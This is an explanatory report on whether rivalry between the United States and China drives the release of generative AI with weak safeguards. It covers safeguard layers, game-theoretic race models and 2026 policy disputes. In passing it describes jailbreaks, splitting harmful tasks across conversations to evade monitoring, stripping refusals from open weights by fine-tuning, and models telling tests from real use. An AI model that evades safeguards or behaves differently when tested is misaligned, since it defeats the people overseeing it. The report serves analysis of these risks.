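# Geopolitical rivalry and the release of generative AI tools without safeguards

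## What an AI tool without safeguards is, and how states come to release one

Generative AI tools produce text, images, sound or computer code from a user's instructions. When used as "agents", they also carry out whole tasks on a computer. Private companies build nearly all of these tools, and most of the leading companies are American or Chinese. Governments buy the tools, fund some of the companies and write the rules for all of them. Competition between the United States and China over the technology has intensified since 2023.

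A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour of a generative AI tool. A weakly guarded tool is one whose safeguards are absent, easy to defeat, or removable by whoever holds it. People who study AI policy disagree about whether rivalry between states leads governments to put weakly guarded tools into use, and whether this makes catastrophes such as a mass-casualty attack or an unintended war more likely.

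Weak safeguards are a matter of degree. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still bypass the safeguards of tested models about half the time. So a weakly guarded tool differs from an ordinary one in how much effort it takes to abuse and in whether anyone can notice the abuse.

### The layers of safeguard

Developers layer several safeguards so that if an attack gets past one, the next may stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped write, describes these layers in detail.

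Developers start building safeguards into a model during training, when they can remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the text it learns from so that it never picks up the knowledge. They then train the model on human ratings of its answers, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Some prompts, called jailbreaks, still get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Developers collect these and train the model against each one that works, but this work never finishes. One crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

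Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out, and block what looks harmful. They work well against casual misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Usage rules are terms of service or contract terms that forbid things like weapons design or domestic surveillance. They prevent misuse only if someone can see a breach and act on it.

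The developer monitors accounts for signs of misuse and can close them. This matters because users can jailbreak a tool without sending any suspicious message, by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asking them in separate conversations. Refusal training and filters mostly deal with one exchange at a time, so only someone who can look across the whole account has much chance of catching this.

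In pre-release testing, the developer tries to draw out the model's worst behaviour before the public can use it. Government bodies also do this, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing doesn't block anything by itself, but the results help the developer decide whether to release the model and which other safeguards to switch on. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing is getting harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

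### What is left when the model changes hands

Most of these layers depend on who runs the model. There are three common arrangements: the developer runs it and sells access (a closed model), a government installs it on its own network, or the developer publishes the trained parameters, the "weights", for anyone to download, run and modify (an open-weight model).

| Layer | Run by its developer | On a government network | Published as open weights |
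|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Applies | Applies, though the developer may supply a version that refuses less | Applies until someone trains it away |
| Filters | Apply, and the developer updates them | Depends on the contract | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Usage rules | Developer can enforce them | Binding on paper; breaches may be invisible to the developer | Licence terms that are very hard to enforce |
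| Monitoring and withdrawal | Apply | Anything from developer staff on site to no view at all | None; nobody can recall the copies |
| Pre-release testing | Developer can repeat it after each update | Customer can test as well | Last chance to act on the results |

Safeguards vary most on government networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract under which the company's models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates its own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. It says other laboratories have "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The technical distinction is real, though OpenAI is promoting its own deal over its competitors'. Google reportedly accepted looser terms, agreeing to adjust its safety settings at the government's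 request, according to reporting by The Information relayed in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who had tried to stop the deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has allowed exceptions to its usage rules for selected government customers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example and keeps the bans on weapons design, disinformation campaigns and domestic surveillance. The company also sells government models that, it says, "refuse less" when they handle classified material and went through the same safety testing as its other models. Refusing less does not always make a model less safe, since an intelligence analyst may need a summary of a document that an ordinary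 model would refuse to summarize. But Anthropic says it has no visibility into the model and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to a court filing covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic relies on the customer's promise to follow the usage rules, and the model's training is the only safeguard from the developer that still acts on each request.

Safety training stays in a model after it is installed on a military network, and at least one government department regards that as a defect. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused a contract term, and on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one version of that label. The majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment, according to Mondaq's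 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court also relied on updates the company could in theory push. It also reports that a California court struck down a parallel designation in August and that Anthropic is contesting the September ruling.

With open weights, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, and it is easy to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which has some authority because they wrote it for the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports UK AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove a model's refusals.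 Not every abuser needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for everyone else. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there are already thousands of open-weight text models whose makers altered them specifically to disable safeguards. Hosting sites can take such copies down, but this deters few people other than casual users.

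Safeguards are harder to undo when developers remove dangerous material before training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a result in which a model that never saw text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning it later as models with safeguards added after training. However, Tse and colleagues note that a user can still put the missing information in the prompt or let the model search for it. The largest models also need a lot of computing power to run and retrain, which for now limits their worst misuse to well-funded groups, but those groups include states and their proxies.

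*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models share the weakness. Many companies let paying customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers have used that service to strip the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. The objection is correct that training can remove a closed model's refusals, but it is weakened by the host's ability to inspect the customer's training data, filter the altered model's answers and close the account.

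### Four routes from a state to a weakly guarded tool

A government can field an AI tool without safeguards with its own forces. This speeds up their work because staff don't have to work around refusals and no supplier can hold up an operation. In its account of the 2026 dispute, Anthropic says the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". It also says the Pentagon threatened to force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry. OpenAI's contract, if it works as described, shows that a military can also take a model with the developer's filters still running, so a government can decide to field a tool quickly without also deciding to remove its safeguards.

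Encouraging companies to publish open weights brings a country market share and influence. Developers abroad who build on its models get used to its tools and standards, and some of them will later pay for related services. *Beyond the binary*, a mid-2025 study by the European think tank CFG, describes the French company Mistral's open releases as part of France's bid for sovereignty in AI. The drawback is that a rival can download the model the day it is released. CFG thought the United States might therefore encourage openness up to some level of capability and guard models above that level, and it noted doubts about whether Beijing would let Alibaba and DeepSeek keep publishing their best work.

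A government that passes a tool to a state-linked group can say it knew nothing if the group is caught. Such a group may be a company, contractor, criminal gang or militia that acts for a government or with its tolerance. Open weights make denial easier, because the developer has no logs of how a downloaded model is used, which investigators could otherwise use to trace an attack. They also make the handover harder to prove, because a group that uses a public model may have had no help from its government. Bengio and colleagues report, based on AI companies' security analyses, that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations, but proving that a government supplied the tool would take other evidence, such as payments, shared accounts or orders.

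Finally, a government can loosen the rules for developers, for instance by no longer requiring tests before release or by exempting open-weight models from reporting. This speeds up a whole industry without making the government answerable for any particular product. It is also the most indirect route, because a company that may skip a test can still choose to run it. A repealed rule is therefore evidence of a weakly guarded tool only if some developer then does less than the rule required.

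### Two dilemmas

The security dilemma, an idea from international relations, comes up often in this debate. It arises when a state takes steps only to protect itself, but its neighbours feel less safe because they can't be sure of its intentions. They respond with steps of their own, and every state ends up more heavily armed but no more secure.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, and both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

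The two dilemmas call for different remedies. Fear and misreading drive the security dilemma, so inspections or shared test results might ease it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can understand each other perfectly and still defect. They have a reason to stop only if the payoffs change or they expect to meet again many times. People who warn of a "race to the bottom on safety", in which competitors each cut precautions because the others may do so, usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. But it fits only if cutting safeguards gives an advantage. If a tool without safeguards is less reliable, or easier for an enemy to turn against its user, a state that removes the safeguards harms itself whatever its rival does.

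### Telling recklessness from calculation, and geopolitics from commerce

A release is reckless if nobody seriously tried to find out what the tool could do in the worst hands, or if somebody did and the findings made no difference. In a calculated release, the people responsible know the danger and accept it. Tse and colleagues list practices that leave evidence of calculation: retraining the model for harm before release and measuring the result, comparing the model with what is already available to estimate how much risk the release adds (the "marginal risk"), and releasing it in stages, to vetted testers first. OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss open-weight models for harm in 2025 and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Z.AI says it let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. CFG found that Meta had released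 its Llama 4 models with no public assessment against Meta's own safety framework, which looks bad, though a company can test without publishing the results. For a military release, the equivalent evidence would be test reports, signed waivers, and whether officials had fixed the deployment date before the testers reported.

A calculated decision to release a tool can still be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk, each defensible when compared with the models already available, can add up to a large one. A government may also calculate carefully that most of the harm will fall on other people.

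Motive is harder to establish. A release has a geopolitical motive if the people who decided on it would have kept the safeguards had there been no rival state to worry about. Nobody can observe what they would have done without the rival, so the evidence has to be indirect. The best evidence would be a document from before the decision in which officials name the rival and connect it to the particular safeguard they dropped. Government money or threats that push a company to act against its commercial interest would also count, as would a rule change that comes soon after a rival's breakthrough and covers only the uses in which the two states compete.

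A commercial motive should lead to different behaviour. CFG mentions companies that give models away to win users or to raise demand for their other products. Such a company would treat a domestic competitor the same way as a foreign one. If Alibaba or DeepSeek kept publishing while Beijing objected, that would be strong evidence of a commercial motive, or of a sincere belief in open science, which CFG also lists among the reasons for openness.

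Public statements deserve the least weight, because a company that wants a contract or lighter regulation gains by invoking an enemy. OpenAI gives "growing threats from potential adversaries" as a reason for its Pentagon deal, yet in the same document it says it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work. It cites rivalry as a reason to supply the military, but not as a reason to supply a tool with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's account, if accurate, shows a state pressing for the removal of safeguards against the supplier's wishes. It does not show that China was the reason, since a defence department might refuse to let a contractor limit its operations even without a serious rival.

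People hold three main views on rivalry and safeguards. Some think rivalry drives states and their companies to cut safeguards, and that this raises the risk of catastrophe. Others think falling behind a hostile state is the greater danger, so some loss of caution is justified to stay ahead. A third group thinks the main cause is commercial competition, domestic politics or a belief in openness, and expects weakly guarded tools to appear whether or not states are rivals.

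## The view that rivalry makes states cut safety

Some people blame rivalry between states for the release of AI with weak safeguards. They argue that two sensible governments can each reason correctly about the other and still release AI that neither would have released without a rival.

Most people who argue that rivalry makes states cut safety have in mind a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or for superintelligence, which would be far better than any human. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which opposes the race, describes military and intelligence leaders as afraid that the first country with AGI could gain a lead nobody else could make up. Politicians talk this way in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, and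 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believed either remark would have a reason to drop safeguards, though neither remark is evidence that a government has done so.

Precautions take time. If a developer spends two months testing a model and retraining it to refuse requests for help with weapons, the model comes out two months later. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call safety "a tax on capability". Only the state that takes the precautions bears this burden, while everyone, including its rival, benefits from avoiding a disaster. A careful state that finishes second has lost time to its precautions and is still exposed to whatever the winner releases.

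Fear of a rival may also lead states to cut safety. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that he privately urged the US government to wait for more calculations and tests. His team showed that ignition was improbable, though he and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. The case fits the argument, but fear of Germany only limited the physicists' precautions, since they did investigate the danger before the test.

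When one state cuts safety, its rival has a reason to do the same. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares this to the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted to live under the threat of nuclear war, but each kept building weapons for fear of falling behind.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety levels do not affect these probabilities.

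A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who reuse the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that at e = 0.4 a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

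Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

- It can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so holding back is worth (1 − e)s.

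Overtaking pays when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Safety can't exceed 1, so the full rule is

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead stays the same, halving enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

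The runner-up's choices confirm the second result. If the leader chooses total safety, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning is then worth about 0.7 to it, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.6, the runner-up has to go down to 0.3 to win. Winning is then worth 0.3, the same as holding back, so it gains nothing by overtaking. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success and will overtake if it can do so with any safety at all. The leader therefore has to cut to 0.3, where the runner-up could draw level only by taking no precautions.

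The leader has no reason to add precautions either. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the same rule as a limiting case of a more general model. They also find that the runner-up's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.3 in the example with an enmity of 0.5. The two teams' scores are then equal, so if the leader became any more careful, it would lose to a rival whose AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

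People often make the stronger claim that states fear a rival's victory more than an accident. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Taken literally, the slogan means an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. But in their model, the risk can be high even when teams fear a disaster more than losing. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, both teams think a disaster would be twice as bad as losing, yet the chance of one is still 40%.

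These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on this scale or expressed one country's lead in units of safety.

### What raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, a team can make up for low capability by cutting precautions. When it is large, differences in capability usually decide the race. Their formulas give these risks:

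| Teams | Enmity | μ | Capabilities each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Everyone's | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Everyone's | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Only its own | 56% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Everyone's | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Nobody's | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only its own | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Everyone's | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Everyone's | 23% |

Enmity raises the danger because it gives the state that is behind more to gain by overtaking, so the leader has to cut safety further to stay ahead. If two states could share the winnings, losing would hurt less and both could take more precautions. Bova and colleagues study a promise of this kind, in which companies pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The pledge works only if the other companies believe that the winner will pay.

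With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. When μ is 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can make the winner less likely to have cut safety, because only weak teams cut it and the winner of a crowded race is rarely weak.

Less intuitively, the risk rises as teams know more about capability, from 0% to 33% and then to 42% in the three rows where μ is 2. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, may well be ahead already, in which case cutting safety would only add risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, because it is likely to lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts safety if a rival is close behind.

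But more knowledge doesn't always make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when teams learn their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, because some leaders discover that they are far enough ahead to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model also includes luck, find that public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

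The historical examples point both ways on whether information about a rival speeds up a race. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority, but he changed his mind after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. In the missile race, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built up its own force quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Both cases are better evidence that information affects how fast states build than that it makes them drop precautions.

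### From research teams to states

The teams in the model could be companies in the same city. To apply it to geopolitics, one has to show that states have the same incentives. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do this with a "rivalry coefficient", ψ, which measures how much a state minds its rival's progress. The state's security is

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability.

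They assume that ψ is above zero and that work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses to make its AI safer then loses security if its rival keeps going. They conclude that the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and that both cut alignment to the minimum they can get away with, which is below the level best for the world.

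The formula doesn't quite establish this. Suppose a state has a capability of 1 if it races and 0.8 if it takes precautions. With ψ at 2, each state gets −1 if both race and −0.8 if both are careful. If only one races, it gets −0.6 and the other gets −1.2. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had been careful, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With ψ at 0.5, each gets 0.5 if both race and only 0.4 if both are careful, so there is no dilemma.

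The formula also leaves out the harm a disaster would do, so a state gains by cutting precautions even when ψ is zero, meaning it doesn't mind its rival's progress. The formula therefore can't show that rivalry makes states cut safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is better in this respect, because every team takes full precautions when enmity is zero.

Catalini and colleagues use the same coefficient for competition between AI companies, so their reasoning isn't specific to states. Their work is also awkward to cite for anyone who blames rivalry for open-weight releases, because they think jailbreaks already make closed models' safeguards easy to get past and that openness lets outsiders find and fix dangerous faults faster.

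Rendall and colleagues, who focus on superpowers, argue that a race to superintelligence would carry three risks: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of humanity's future to AI. The first risk arises because at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Weaker nuclear states that were losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile arsenals, so each side might think it was stronger, or panic because it believed the other was about to leap ahead. Most of these dangers would exist even if no one built superintelligence.

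Rendall and colleagues discuss weak safeguards mainly in connection with losing control of AI. They say that a race would leave less time to solve alignment and draw money and researchers away from it. Secrecy would make it harder for rivals to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. Developers might also loosen the restraints on their systems to keep up. Within a country, a government can stop this by regulating every competitor at once, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so the least careful competitor could decide the outcome for everyone.

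They doubt that the United States and China have started racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously trying to get there first. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They worry that talk of a race could start one, and point out that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground. If they are right, a race to superintelligence can't explain the weakly guarded tools already in use, though rivalry over other uses of AI still might.

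In the 2013 model of a race to superintelligence, only the winner can cause a disaster. Today's tools also differ in this respect, because once their safeguards are removed or bypassed, they can help an attacker whether or not the country that released them is ahead. When Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk, the race becomes more dangerous. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the danger, so it has less reason to be careful.

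### What the argument depends on

The argument that rivalry makes states cut safety depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that losing is much less frightening without such an advantage, because the other states can resist the winner together and catch up in time. In the model, this means that enmity is low. Most generative AI in use now plausibly gives no decisive advantage. An army that gets a tool for summarizing intelligence six months after its rival is at a disadvantage for six months. The argument is stronger for a system that could rapidly improve itself or disable a rival's nuclear forces, but Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think that countermeasures or espionage would eliminate even that lead.

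What leaders believe they would gain by winning the race may matter more than what they would actually gain. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is greatest when two states are nearly level and each fears what the other would do with a lead. But they also argue that pausing can be in a state's own interest if its fear of losing control is strong enough.

The argument also requires a real trade-off between safety and speed. This is an assumption of the 2013 model, in which each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. The assumption roughly holds for testing before release, which takes time, and for filters, which use computing power. But it fails for protection against agent hijacking, in which an enemy hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, because an army that left this protection out would mainly endanger itself. So if the argument is right, states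 under pressure will cut some safeguards much sooner than others, starting with those that mainly protect outsiders, such as refusals to help with attacks on civilians. Even where the trade-off is real, it may be small compared with differences in skill and resources. In the model, raising μ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk for two bitter rivals from 67% to 23%.

Laggards do not always cut corners on safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is only moderately hostile or is far less capable than the leader.

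Finally, the states must be unable to make an agreement that holds. In the pessimistic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state races whenever leading is better than following, even if it expects to lose either way. If it would lose 2 by leading and 5 by following, it races. A voluntary pause doesn't change those payoffs, so each side still gains by breaking it. Stafford and Trager are more hopeful in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). They describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize is large, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range.

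Inspection is another obstacle. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) draw on research finding that arms control often fails because checks thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. AI makes this worse because the same systems have civilian and military uses, so inspectors would need to look more closely to tell which use a system serves. Katzke and Futerman still expect states to accept considerable exposure for a treaty on superintelligence because they would gain so much from it. The difficulty also depends on how a state releases its tools. Inspectors can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but a model on a military network is what a government would least want a rival to inspect.

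## The view that falling behind is the greater danger

Many people who favour speed accept that rivalry leads states to cut precautions. They still want their own country to go fast, because they think defeat or coercion by a hostile state with better AI would be worse than the accidents haste might cause.

People who hold this view give three reasons. A hostile power with much better AI could win a war against a slower country, or get its way by threatening war. A country that holds back on its own doesn't make its rival hold back. And a large lead gives a country time to stop and make its systems safe, which it wouldn't have if it were level with its rival.

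*Against racing to AGI* quotes an influential version of this view from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024): "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and in the race to build AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The idea that superiority brings safety is much older. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued in the 1960s that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side gets what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight.

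Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions in the case for racing: that someone could build AGI soon, that controlling it when rivals don't would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that another state is racing or probably will. None of these is about democracy, so a Chinese official could accept all four and conclude that China should race. To argue that the world should want the United States to win, one must also assume that the United States would do less harm with such an advantage than China would. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first. An essay from the investment firm a16z goes further, stating that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance."

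### What the two governments say

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of prosperity and national security. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety three days earlier, through a different order, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Order 14179 required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of AI dominance, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

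The order is weak evidence that rivalry made the United States drop safeguards. It does not name China or any particular safeguard, and its call for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" is a domestic complaint. It also applies mainly to government rather than private companies, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A later order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains" and accuses Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry".

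Trump was more explicit about China in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way". He also said winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but called losing the American edge a national security threat.

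In a television interview in November, Trump said the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", but he opposed any regulation that would put the country in "a deep second position". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes his incorrect claim that China has none. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes binding Chinese rules, in force since 2023, that require security assessments and content reviews before a generative model is deployed. The error matters because restraint puts American developers at less of a disadvantage if China's developers also have to wait for approval.

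A few days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that one country's restraint doesn't bind the other, because international rules could bind both, though China might not obey them.

China's leaders have also described AI as a field in which the country must not fall behind. In 2018 Xi Jinping called on China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology, urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". China's ambassador to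 the United Nations accused "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of seeking technological hegemony.

There are signs that this thinking affected regulation. In their final 2023 rules, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept the security assessments and the political controls on content. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri sees a narrower version of the American pattern here, but warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. Xi's more recent language is less combative. In July 2026 he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The remark is consistent with wanting cooperation and with wanting to stop a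 rival from pulling ahead. None of these Chinese statements presents a lead in AI as a way to gain time for safety.

### When racing is the best choice

In game theory, a choice is dominant if it is the best one whatever the other player does. For racing to be dominant, two things have to be true:

- If the rival holds back, racing alone is better than both holding back.
- If the rival races, racing too is better than letting it race alone.

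Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that satisfy both conditions and then revise them in three steps. The table gives the payoffs for one state, and its rival faces the same ones.

| What the payoffs include | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Greater risk of catastrophe if both race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
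| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

If both states race, counting the shared catastrophe lowers each one's payoff from 2 to 1. That is still better than the 0 a state gets by holding back while its rival races, so neither has a reason to stop.

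The third row reflects doubts about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only in the strict sense. Racing is still weakly dominant, because a state does better by racing if its rival races and equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back.

A state has a positive reason to hold back only in the last row. That row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one third. That threshold is only illustrative, because the numbers are meant to rank the outcomes, not to give their exact value.

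So in these tables only the gains from cooperation change the order of the payoffs, though a bad enough catastrophe could also change it by itself. If a mutual race were worth −1, which is worse than letting the rival win, each state would want to race if its rival held back and give way if its rival raced, as in a game of chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, but leave this out of their payoffs. They also leave the payoff for racing alone at 4 when they add the catastrophe, although a state could cause one without any competition. If that risk reduced the 4 to 2, the game would be a stag hunt even without gains from cooperation.

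Supporters of speed can best reply that the rival's racing creates most of the danger anyway. If China races whatever the United States does, the risk of catastrophe makes the outcome where both race and the outcome where only China races worse by almost the same amount, so racing is still the better choice for the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection themselves but don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

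They answer that no state is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. As in their later paper with Rendall, they doubt that a race to AGI has begun. They point out that in 2025 governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many leading models. The American president's talk of winning has since given Beijing more reason to think that the United States is racing. Companies on both sides have also kept up their pace. In September 2026, when several American executives called for a slowdown, ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models and the main American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12, according to NDTV. These launches show strong commercial competition, but they aren't evidence that either government is racing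 to AGI.

A state might also stop its rival without racing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but are unsure whether states should try it. If the projects became too secure to hack or sabotage secretly, the only threat left would be a missile strike on a data centre.

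### Whether dropping safeguards gains a lead

A state can speed up by building data centres or by dropping safety rules, and the payoff tables don't distinguish between the two. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* addresses the second, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that this sacrifice rests on three false promises: that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead, that fewer rules will make developers much faster, and that the lead will improve a country's security more than the missing rules weaken it.

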